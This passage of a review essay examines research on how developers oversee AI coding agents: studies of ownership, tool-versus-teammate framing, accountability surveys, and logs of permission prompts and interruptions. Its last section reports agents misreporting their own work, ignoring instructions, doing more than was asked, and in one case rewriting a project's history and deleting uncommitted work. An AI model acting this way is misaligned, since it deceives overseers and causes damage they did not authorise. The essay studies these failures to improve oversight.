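A developer who has to answer for code needs to remember what it does and accept it as theirs. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested recall and sense of ownership among computer science students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. The students had 30 minutes to write three functions in C. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the rest could use Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis covered 55 students.

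Participants with ChatGPT scored 89% on programming, compared with 69% for those with Google, and finished in 16 minutes instead of 24. This fits the trade-off prediction about routine work, but the experiment did not test what happens when automation fails.

Afterwards, the students with ChatGPT considered only 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% in the Google group. About 38% of them named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author, while nobody gave Google either role. They also remembered less about the tasks they had just finished, scoring 41% on a quiz, compared with 53% for the Google group. The gap was about the same two days later. Bergh and Vassar also asked everyone to recall one line of the code they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 41%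 of the ChatGPT group could not recall any part of a line, compared with 4% of the Google group.

The two groups forgot at similar rates, so the difference in memory arose while the students were working. The ChatGPT group may have engaged less deeply with the problems or may have spent less time on them. Bergh and Vassar can't separate these explanations, because using ChatGPT itself reduced the time students spent. The distinction matters little to someone who has to answer for the code next month.

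These results fit the authority prediction, which is that people own a result more clearly when they selected the decision themselves. But the experiment compared having an AI with not having one, whereas the prediction is about different ways of using one. The students used ChatGPT in two ways. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to test or debug it. If the prediction is right, the second group should claim much more of the code. A proper test would assign students to one method or the other, because those who chose to write their own code may have been more confident programmers from the start.

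Students who feel less ownership of their code could still be willing to take the blame if it failed. A student who calls ChatGPT the main author may just be describing honestly who wrote the code. The poorer recall is a more serious problem for accountability, but it is limited evidence. Developers can reread their code before a meeting with the finance department, whereas these students had to answer from memory. Also, nobody asked the students to justify a decision or explain a failure.

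### Whether the word "teammate" changes anything

If people share responsibility with a teammate but not with a tool, calling an agent a teammate might make them check its work less. Testing this requires calling the same software a teammate for some people and a tool for others, but most of the relevant experiments have changed the software itself.

In *Assistance or Disruption* (2025), programmers used assistants that either waited for a prompt or offered help without being asked. They rated the waiting assistant as more tool-like, giving it an average of 5.67, compared with 3.61 for one of the proactive versions. One programmer said that its talking and checking in made them treat it "more like an actual human". An assistant's behaviour can therefore make it seem like a partner, whatever the product is called, but the experiment can't show what effect the name alone would have.

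Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, gave 17 student teams an AI teammate called Alex Ivy for five weekly sessions. The 48 students were taking a course in learning analytics, and their teamwork did not involve programming. In some teams, Alex Ivy challenged ideas that the group had agreed on too quickly, while in others it encouraged quieter members to speak. Students found the encouraging version less helpful in every session analysed, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the students who worked with it used words such as "teammate" more often when reflecting on that work. Their ratings of how well the team worked together also rose over the weeks, from below those of teams with the challenging version to above them.

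The students who talked most about having a teammate were therefore not the ones who found the agent most useful. What people call an agent may thus be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Nixon and colleagues point out that the teams may even have bonded over putting up with an unhelpful agent. The researchers did not measure how carefully anyone checked the agent's contributions.

The closest thing to a test of the name alone is an experiment with 813 managers in human resources and finance, described in a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

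On average, the description did not significantly affect how well managers found errors, whether they asked for further review, or whom they held accountable. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection first among the things the trial would study, so this null result deserves more attention than it has received.

Wiles and colleagues did find differences among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their organisational charts. In this group, managers with an AI "tool" scored 44% on accuracy, and those with an AI "employee" scored about 7 percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 16%. The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were right. Managers with an AI "employee" also assigned 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.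 Their requests for further review rose by 22 points from 50%, even though unnecessary requests cost them money. Describing the author as a human employee did not produce the same drop in accuracy.

Diffusion of responsibility would produce this pattern of less checking, less ownership and more reliance on somebody else to look again. The name may also matter only where people take it seriously. At a company with no AI employees, "ALEX-3, your AI employee" may sound like a gimmick. But the evidence for this is much weaker than a sample of 813 suggests. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at organisations with agents on their charts. If the same share applied in the experiment, about 190 participants came from such organisations, or roughly 60 for each description. Those organisations also differed from the others in size and industry, although Wiles and colleagues found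 that neither difference, nor the managers' own use of AI, produced the same pattern.

The descriptions also differed in more than the AI's label. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using the AI and had drafted the documents with it themselves. The "employee" group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, reported to them and had drafted the documents. Six months on the job suggests a track record, and a good one is a reason to check the work less, whether an employee or a tool produced it. People may also feel more responsible for a document they supposedly drafted. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the word "employee".

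Not all public accounts of the study mention its main limitation, which is that the effect appeared only in some organisations. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* gives the 16% figure for the group it applies to. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consulting firm whose research institute helped run the study, says that managers found 18% fewer errors but does not mention the limitation. A company that has never put an AI agent on its org chart could easily assume that the 18% figure applies to its own managers.

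*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two experiments with 400 participants each. In the first, participants screened investments with an AI framed as either a tool or a teammate. The second used the same framings for moderating online content and also varied whether accountability was low or high. It could therefore show whether having to answer for the result cancels out any slackening caused by the word "teammate". The data description does not give effect sizes.

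Descriptions can change behaviour when they give people information. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied on a writing assistant about 20% less on average after reading what values it supposedly held. Learning that an assistant has particular values gives a writer a specific reason to reject some of its suggestions, but the word "teammate" gives no hint about where the mistakes might be.

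None of these experiments on names and descriptions tested programmers, and there appears to be no published experiment that changes only whether programmers' AI is called a "tool" or a "teammate". The closest evidence comes from engineers who chose their own label. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), those who described the AI as a junior colleague were more likely to say that they reviewed its work carefully, but they did not consistently ask it for secure code during coding sessions. The label people choose may reflect how they think they should work more than it predicts what they do.

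A proper test with programmers would give everyone the same agent and the same defective code, and change only whether the instructions call the agent a "tool" or a "teammate". Suppose programmers fix 39% of silent defects when the agent is called a "tool", as they did in the gym experiment, and that calling it a "teammate" reduces this by 16%, to about 33%. Researchers would need more than 900 silent defects under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The gym experiment had 71 in total.

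## What developers and designers say in interviews and surveys

Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed 33 designers and developers at three multinational technology companies about how they decide what role a language model should have. One company makes consumer technology, another sells cloud services and business software, and the third works on search and AI infrastructure. The participants had between 2 and more than 15 years of experience, and each interview lasted about an hour.

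The researchers used constructivist grounded theory, building categories from what participants described instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They avoided the words "tool" and "teammate" and asked about real occasions when a team had considered, used, limited or set aside a model. Participants cared about how capable the model was and whether it could take a role that fit their company's existing lines of responsibility.

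The labels "tool" and "teammate" seem to be the researchers' own. Participants spoke of "working with" or "pairing with" a model, but none of the remarks quoted in the paper contains either label. Banning the word "teammate" from a company's documents would therefore probably not remove the worry.

The interview questions may also have steered the results. The guide includes questions about who was ultimately responsible for the model's outputs, how people reviewed them, what limits they had set, and what made using the model feel acceptable. These topics closely match four of the researchers' five dimensions. The interviewers used the guide flexibly and did not ask everyone every question, but the interviews can't show how often participants would have raised accountability unprompted. In follow-up interviews, 15 of the participants read summaries of the emerging patterns and compared them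 with their own work. This helps refine the categories, but it is a weak test of them because people easily recognise themselves in a plausible summary.

### Five dimensions and the older theory

Vishwarupe and colleagues summarised the difference between the two roles along these dimensions:

| Dimension | Tool framing | Teammate framing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | A person leads, and the model suggests or drafts | Spread out or hard to see; the model contributes to reasoning or judgement |
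| Accountability ownership | Clearly a person's, and easy to justify | Diffuse or disputed |
| Oversight | Explicit reviews, checkpoints and limits | Hard to formalise or enforce |
| Error interpretation | A limitation of the tool, or misuse of it | Unclear who is responsible |
| Organisational acceptability | Often acceptable under existing rules | Often disputed or delayed |

Decision authority resembles the levels of automation, but practitioners became uneasy at an earlier stage than the theory would suggest. They hesitated when a model contributed to reasoning or interpretation, which is largely the analysis stage, whereas Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more willing to automate analysis than decisions. The practitioners may have good reason to worry sooner, because a language model's analysis often comes as a fluent argument for a particular choice. If the assistant explains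 that companies normally refund the list price, a developer who then chooses the list price has mostly accepted the assistant's choice.

The interviews are consistent with the authority prediction that ownership is clearest when a person makes the decision. One software engineer was comfortable with a model making suggestions while "I'm still deciding", because the person accountable for a decision has to be able to stand behind it.

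The practitioners and the older research differ most on oversight. Practitioners took a review step or checkpoint as a sign that people were in control. Human-factors researchers would want to know whether anyone pays attention at the checkpoint. Thinking of the LLM as a tool might even reduce that attention, since a team satisfied that a person is in charge has less reason to measure what that person catches. The interviews can't show whether this happens, because nobody counted defects.

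The practitioners' view of errors is harder to reconcile with their view of authority. They treated a tool's mistakes as limitations of the tool rather than failures of judgement. But if a person decides and owns the result, shipping the list-price refund was also a failure of that person's judgement. "Limitation or misuse" covers only the tool and its user, and leaves out the manager who demanded more changes than anyone could read. Parasuraman and Riley would have called that demand abuse.

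Organisational acceptability suggests a cause of disuse that the older theory largely missed. That theory predicts that people reject automation after seeing it make mistakes. The interviewees described delaying or avoiding technically capable systems because they couldn't establish who would be accountable, which could happen even with a model that had made no visible mistakes. Avoiding a system that nobody can answer for may be the right decision, so whether it counts as disuse depends on what the team lost by avoiding it.

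### Welcome teammates and redesigned roles

Some participants valued a model that worked like a colleague, especially for brainstorming and early design, where its output was provisional. One engineer compared it to brainstorming with another engineer, but said you still had to do the final reasoning yourself. In the refund case, a developer might ask the model for five ways to handle a customer who cancels halfway through a month. A bad idea matters little at that point because nothing has shipped. This is consistent with the older advice to give machines more freedom where errors do little harm.

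Teams also changed a model's role when that role made them uncomfortable, by narrowing its task, adding review steps, or rearranging the work so that people remained visibly in control. One participant's team limited what the model could do "so reviews stayed human". An applied AI engineer attributed a breakthrough to making the model's role clearer, not to improving the model. When teams couldn't make the role clear, they often gave up on the system, even though they recognised it might have performed better.

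Such redesigns can differ greatly in what they achieve. A team worried about refunds could have its billing lead write the rule for the refund amount and let the agent write only the code, which would move the most important choice from the agent to a person. Another team could leave that choice to the agent and require a second approval on the pull request. Both teams would visibly have a person in control, but the second approver could still miss the discount error, just as adding a co-pilot in Skitka's experiment did not reduce the number of missed events.

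### How much is true by definition

Vishwarupe and colleagues include clear human responsibility in their description of a tool, then report that participants had few worries about responsibility when a model was a tool. This finding is partly true by definition, because a system with unclear responsibility would not fit their description of a tool.

The brainstorming cases raise the same problem for the table's teammate column. The model counts as a teammate because it contributed to the reasoning, but ownership stayed clear, which contradicts that column. Someone could instead call the model a tool because a person had the final say, but that would make the table correct only by reclassifying the exception.

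Other findings are not circular. Teams often did not ship systems whose ownership was unclear, which is informative because they could have shipped them anyway. The researchers also drew a diagram that puts the model's agency and the clarity of accountability on separate axes, so the two can vary independently.

The interviews mostly compare models under clear human ownership with models that share authority and have no clear owner. Either the model's role or the lack of an owner could explain developers' unease in that comparison. A better test would classify systems without reference to responsibility, for example by who chose the refund amount and who could block the merge. Suppose a company has four teams, and the developer chooses the refund amount in two of them and the agent in the other two. One team of each kind has a named person who must answer for refunds, and the other has nobody.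 If the model's role causes the unease, both teams whose agent chooses the amount should be uneasy. If the lack of an owner causes it, the two teams without an owner should be uneasy, whoever chooses the amount.

### Measuring accountability and autonomy separately

A survey at Microsoft avoids part of this problem. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 448 of the company's developers. They rated how accountable they felt for various tasks, how much they identified with them, and how important and demanding the tasks were. In separate written answers, they described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle.

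The researchers used three language models to sort 1,535 of these preferences into five levels of automation, and checked a sample by hand. At level 2, AI only suggests. At level 3, it produces the work, which takes effect once the developer approves it. At level 4, it decides and acts unless the developer objects, and at level 5, it acts alone.

Developers accepted level 3 at most in 74% of the answers. The typical limit was level 3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, but level 2 for design and for work such as mentoring and communication. One developer would accept suggestions on a design but did not want AI to "handle" any of it, "given that I am accountable for it".

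Across the whole scale, feeling accountable had no detectable relationship with the level a developer accepted. But at the step from suggesting to producing, a one-standard-deviation increase in felt accountability multiplied the odds of allowing AI to produce the work by 0.82. If a developer with average felt accountability had a 60% chance of allowing it, a developer one standard deviation higher would have a 55% chance. This step is close to the boundary between levels 3 and 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where, according to the authority prediction, ownership begins to weaken. The result gives the prediction some support. However, the effect is small, and the survey measured what accountable people allow, not whether they feel less accountable afterwards.

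Accountability had no clear effect on whether developers would move from approving AI's actions to only having a veto. They were less willing to take this step for tasks they identified with and more willing for demanding ones. The odds ratio for accountability was 0.91 at this step (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.09) and 0.82 at the step that determines whether AI may act (0.70 to 0.98). These intervals overlap so much that accountability might matter equally at both steps. The data therefore do not support the neat division that Choudhuri and colleagues draw, in which accountability governs whether AI may act, while identity and demands govern whether it may decide.

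The effect of demanding work is more worrying, because the developers who most want to give up approving each change may be the ones least likely to notice when they should veto one. One developer who accepted full automation loved coding but had "simply too much work to do". In the older experiments, people monitored automation worst when they had other work.

Developers also differed in ways that the survey's measures did not capture. The ratings, personal traits and type of task together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted, compared with 49% once the statistical model also included stable differences between individuals. A company that sets one rule for all testing and another for all design would therefore give many of its developers more or less automation than they want.

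The survey covered the next one to three years, so the answers describe what respondents hope AI will do, not how they work now. The classification could also overstate how much autonomy people want AI to have. The researchers put one developer at level 5 for imagining that a product manager could specify tests and "AI handles it", but that developer may have assumed someone would look at the results.

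### From four early adopters to a wider group

Ververs and colleagues also studied how people divide work with agents, starting with four experienced programmers who wrote in detail about using them in 2025. All four held themselves fully accountable for the code but checked it very differently. Armin Ronacher reviewed every line and judged it as if it were handwritten. Simon Willison insisted on proof that the code worked, including manual and automated tests. Mitchell Hashimoto urged others never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review. Peter Steinberger admitted that "most code I don't read", but kept track of the components and how they fitted together.

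Steinberger's approach might work well for the overall design of a billing system, but a developer who knows where the refund function is and what it connects to could still miss that it uses the wrong price. A developer's claim to own the code is therefore poor evidence of how they checked it. The researchers also chose people with established reputations, whose methods may not work for less experienced developers.

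The researchers then compared what these four had written with the answers of 242 survey respondents in 2026, 171 of whom used coding agents. Respondents judged who should do each of 19 tasks. These are some of the answers from agent users:

| Task | Only or mainly the human | About equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
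| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into chunks that a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests or similar tools | 15% | 19% | 66% |

According to Ververs and colleagues, judging which information matters and splitting work into reviewable chunks had both shifted since 2025 from human tasks to tasks shared with agents. They attribute the changes to agents' better handling of context and better planning.

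"Shared" is slightly misleading here. The researchers used the word when the average answer was near the middle of the scale, but only 26% and 30% of users would split these tasks about equally. Most of the others favoured one side or the other, and the average hides their disagreement. The researchers also compared four prominent programmers with a broader group instead of following the same people over time, so some of the change may reflect who was answering.

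Letting an agent decide how to divide its work into chunks could still affect oversight, because the size of a chunk determines how much a reviewer has to read at once. The wrong price is easier to spot when the agent puts the refund rule in its own small pull request than when it puts the rule in a pull request with forty files.

The table also shows that most users would have a person make the final judgement, but far fewer would have a person do most of the work of looking for problems. The person who decides that the refund function is ready may be relying on the agent's list of risks, and would be unlikely to ask about discounts if the list did not mention them.

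Developers who spoke of collaborating with an agent did not generally mean sharing authority with it. For an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, 78% of agent users preferred to collaborate closely with the agent rather than divide the work cleanly, compared with 34% for a familiar task that was easy to check. In the 154 written answers, the most common way of collaborating was to question the agent until the developer understood its work, followed by using it as an adviser while keeping the final say. The researchers coded these answers with an AI agent and warn that the frequencies are imprecise, but the answers clearly include people who describe the work as teamwork and still keep authority over the agent as they would over a tool.

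Ververs and colleagues call the notion of AI autonomy "a dead end". They see agents as tools, and think the main problem is whether the agent understands what the developer meant and whether the developer understands the resulting code. This is a useful correction to studies that measure only how much control people give up, but a developer and an agent who understood each other perfectly would still need to settle questions of authority, such as who can stop a merge.

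People who used agents more also trusted AI tools more (correlation 0.58), and 36% of agent users agreed that they trusted their tools more than themselves for many tasks. They could be growing complacent, but people who already trusted AI may have adopted agents sooner. More trust may also be justified if the tools have improved.

### Answering for code that people only partly understand

The strongest agreement in that survey was about accountability. Among agent users, 90% agreed and 2% disagreed that a developer whose agent writes defective code should be just as accountable as if they had written it themselves. Among non-users, 94% agreed and 3% disagreed. Most respondents also accepted that the defect could be the AI's error, a person's error or both (86% of users and 77% of non-users). They evidently do not think an error by the AI excuses the developer.

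Agreement was much weaker in a survey that gave people a harder case. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. It asked who is accountable for how a change behaves in production when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 48% chose the person who requested the change, while 14% chose the person who approved it and the other 38% chose neither.

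The surveys had different respondents and different questions, so the drop from 90% to 48% doesn't measure the effect of more automation. But it does suggest that the near-unanimity depends on the case. People can easily agree that a developer who used an agent should answer for it when the statement mentions nobody else, but they disagree about who should answer for the result when the case involves a request, an approval and an automatic merge.

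The LeadDev survey also raises doubts about whether the accountable person could explain the code. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. If this figure and the 90% agreement on accountability held for the same group of developers, at least 64% of them would accept responsibility for agents' mistakes without being very confident that they understood the code as thoroughly as human-written code.

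In the survey, 82% of respondents reported that developers at their organisation still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% understood the intent of the changes without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. In the refund case, a reviewer could understand that the change is meant to give customers their money back and still miss the error, which is in a detail.

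In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written, though people may review that code too. An agent that misunderstands the refund rule may repeat the mistake in its review, just as it may when it writes its own tests. The survey also found that 74% always or usually had a person verify what an AI review tool flagged. This catches false alarms but not defects the tool missed.

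Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said the standards were applied unevenly, and 42% said their organisations left the matter to each team. Without agreed standards, blame is harder to assign fairly, because a reviewer who missed the discount error can't show that they took the expected care. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so most would also struggle to tell whether their reviews worked.

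CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe that their reviewers are overwhelmed and that agents should not check their own work. That is a reason to treat the exact percentages cautiously, though the survey also found a lot of manual review, which is less helpful to CodeRabbit.

CodeRabbit holds its own engineers accountable for accuracy. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review have to send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. This is closer to the kind of accountability that reduced errors in Skitka's experiments than a name in the change history is. But the company has not shown that these rules work, and engineers might respond by avoiding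 difficult changes.

### Editing, pasting and feeling ownership

Developers who edit AI-written code may not always check it. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) surveyed 131 software professionals in 14 countries. They found that 83% used generated code as a reference and modified it, while 36% pasted it in directly. Since these figures add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents did both, presumably for different tasks. About 66% asked for explanations before implementing code.

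Modifying code is weak evidence of effective oversight, because a developer could rename the variables in the refund function and tidy its layout but keep the wrong price. Pasting code unchanged can also be reasonable after a careful reading. Most respondents had used ChatGPT, where pasting is a deliberate step. A coding agent puts code directly into the files, so leaving it unchanged requires no action.

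About 53% of respondents were not comfortable with skipping human validation for code in production, 21% accepted skipping it only for non-critical tasks, and 26% were comfortable. Skipping validation only for non-critical tasks is close to the checking rule, because the amount of checking then depends on the possible loss.

Interviews at the bank BNY Mellon suggest why developers may want to write code themselves even when an assistant could do it. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people there about GitHub Copilot. Several valued the sense that they had written the code and were accountable for it. One explained that a developer who wrote most of a program would know where to look when it failed. On this view, ownership is partly practical knowledge, and the finance department needs someone with that knowledge to tell it where else the refund error occurs.

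Reading the generated code may restore some of that ownership. In Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), *Is This Code Mine?*, 18 pairs of students used coding agents to build applications in a week. In a survey of 33 of the students, they credited themselves with about half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code, and most could not explain the code to a colleague or modify it without the agent. Students who had read more of the code felt more ownership. Their sense of ownership was unrelated to how much of the work the agent had done, as measured from the project's records.

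This could mean that reading creates ownership, or that students who already cared about a project read more of its code. The assignment was also extreme, requiring 100,000 lines of code. But if reading creates ownership, a team that delegates the writing could regain some of the ownership it loses by giving people time to read the code.

### Where statements and behaviour come apart

The same students show that people's accounts of their own work can be unreliable. Their assignment required them to label every commit, or recorded change, according to whether an agent had produced it. Pinto and colleagues compared these labels with how much of the code each student later reported having written, and found no association. Since the students supplied the labels too, either account could be wrong, but at least one must have been inaccurate, even though the students gave them within about two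 weeks of each other.

Professionals may report more accurately, but their answer to one question can still be a poor predictor of their answer to another. Chen and colleagues also surveyed nearly 3,000 engineers at BNY Mellon. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, yet about 60% estimated that it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and estimated time saved was only 0.34, so one accounted for about 12% of the variation in the other. A manager who judged productivity by satisfaction would often be wrong, and satisfaction is probably an even worse measure of how carefully people check the output.

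The wording of a question can widen the gap between what people answer and what they do. Ververs and colleagues asked who *should* judge that a change is ready to ship, so the answers describe a standard that developers may not meet. A developer can sincerely answer "the human alone" and still approve forty files without reading them.

One respondent described something close to this. They disliked having to motivate themselves to read and judge the agent's code, and wrote that the work quickly became boring until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". Such admissions are valuable because people have little reason to invent them, but a survey can't show how many others do the same without admitting it.

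Other people may not know they have skipped a check or missed a defect, as Dissanayake and colleagues found in both their interviews and their experiment. If asked whether they check carefully, these people would honestly but mistakenly say yes.

What developers say can also make their behaviour look worse than it is. A developer can have doubts about all AI-written code and still reasonably leave the colour of a button unchecked. The title of the article *96% Engineers Don’t Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It* suggests that half of engineers ignore their own doubts, but to tell whether those engineers are careless, researchers would need to know what they left unchecked and how much harm it could do.

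Surveys have seldom asked how developers accept LLM output or who answers for it. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use AI coding assistants. Only four covered quality assurance, and the review found little research on agents. In the paper's own survey of 57 people at a technology company, many kept between 25% and 50% of the code that the AI generated, but that figure doesn't show whether they kept the right code.

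## What records of real use show

Unlike surveys, logs of coding sessions record what developers did rather than what they remember doing or think they should do. They also cover far more work than any experiment. But they can't show whether developers were right to approve, stop or keep the LLM's work.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic can observe Claude Code use on a very large scale. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.

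Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, whereas complacent users should interrupt less. Complacency would explain only why people give up approving each action, since the agent has usually worked. Anthropic therefore thinks that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users give the agent more freedom without stepping in much more often.

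Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than oversight. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

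Someone who has switched off the prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so part of the rise in interruptions may be former refusals, but this can't easily explain all of it. Suppose that sessions with and without prompts have similar numbers of turns, and that only the mix of the two changed as users gained experience. Overall rates of 5% and 9% would then require people to interrupt in 21% of turns without prompts and only 1% of turns with them. Such a large gap is implausible, so experienced users probably differ in other ways too.

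Experienced users may be giving the agent harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges, which would weaken the case that they monitor it better. For example, the agent might go wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and 30% of an experienced user's. Even if every interruption stopped a real error, the new user would stop half of the errors and the experienced user fewer than a third.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to use it that much.

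Less intervention can accompany better results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people who knew more about the task delegated more. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice's. Yet 28% to 33% of sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise ended in "verified success", compared with 15% for novices. Verified success requires hard evidence such as a commit or passing tests, but faulty code can also pass its tests, as the refund function did.

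### Why 97% approval proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if 1% of prompts were for harmful actions, a reviewer who rejected only those would still approve 99%.

If 10 of 1,000 prompts were harmful, users who approve 97% would refuse 30, and those 30 might include all of the harmful prompts or none of them. An approval rate proves over-reliance only when harmful prompts outnumber refusals. If 60 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, 30 refusals could stop at most half of them. Anthropic does not give the share of harmful prompts, but expects most prompts to be for safe, routine commands.

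Its experiment with paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, is better evidence. At that rate, users would stop one or two of the 10 harmful actions, and nearly all of their 30 refusals would block harmless ones.

A permission prompt is much like an alarm, and if 1% of prompts are for harmful actions, 99% are false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley would expect people to start ignoring such an alarm, and many Claude Code users have gone further and turned prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover Python or similar programs, through which the agent can run almost anything. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this is disuse of a safeguard, and it makes misuse of the agent more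 likely if no other check replaces the prompts.

The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% rate. The rise doesn't show that users became less careful, because the agent and the commands that trigger a prompt may also have changed.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a second model reviews the actions. Counting harm comes closer to measuring effective oversight than counting clicks does. But users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages depend on what the system flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall even if the mode were no safer. Anthropic published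 the comparison to justify making auto mode the default.

### Plans meet more resistance than commands

Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in almost 18,000 sessions from developers who worked on public projects and had chosen to publish their session logs. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of the developers' interruptions.

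In the stage model's terms, a plan concerns selecting a decision and a permission prompt concerns carrying it out. The contrast fits this distinction, as well as the finding that users make most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. Once a developer has approved a plan that includes running the tests, a prompt to run them gives the developer nothing new to decide.

However, the stage model is a guide for designers, not a prediction of where people pay attention, and simpler causes would produce the same contrast. Plans are rare, whereas prompts can appear dozens of times a day. Plans are also usually in plain English, unlike many shell commands. Agents may propose unsatisfactory plans far more often than harmful commands, so even a careful reviewer would reject more plans. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has built nothing yet, and some users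 who reject one may only want to add a sentence to it.

A product could help separate these explanations by asking about execution choices as rarely and as clearly as it asks about plans. After writing the refund function, the agent might ask, "This refunds the list price, even if the customer paid less. Continue?" If developers rejected such choices about as often as they reject plans, the wording and frequency of prompts would probably matter more than the stage of the work.

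Developers' current habits work badly in the refund case, whatever the reason for them. The developer is most likely to object to the plan, which doesn't mention prices, and almost certain to approve the edit that contains the mistake.

### What developers push back on

Baumann and colleagues found that developers also objected after the agent had finished a turn. They did so after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These developers kept using agents despite objecting this often, whereas a simple version of the disuse prediction suggests that they would stop at the first visible mistake. But the logs would soon exclude anyone who gave up on agents.

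Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what developers object to. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including an early release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back, and sorted them by what had gone wrong. Some episodes fell into more than one category:

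| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% |

Faulty code accounted for less than a fifth of the episodes. Developers more often objected that the agent had ignored an instruction. For example, one developer asked for a minimal change to one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

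In 90.5% of episodes, the agent made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Damage was easy to reverse in another 8.4% and hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. These figures offer limited reassurance because they cover only episodes that a developer noticed. They would not include the refund error, since the developer never complained about it. The severity ratings are also the least reliable of the labels. The model's ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of the episodes the experts checked.

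Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The agents therefore relied heavily on someone noticing their mistakes.

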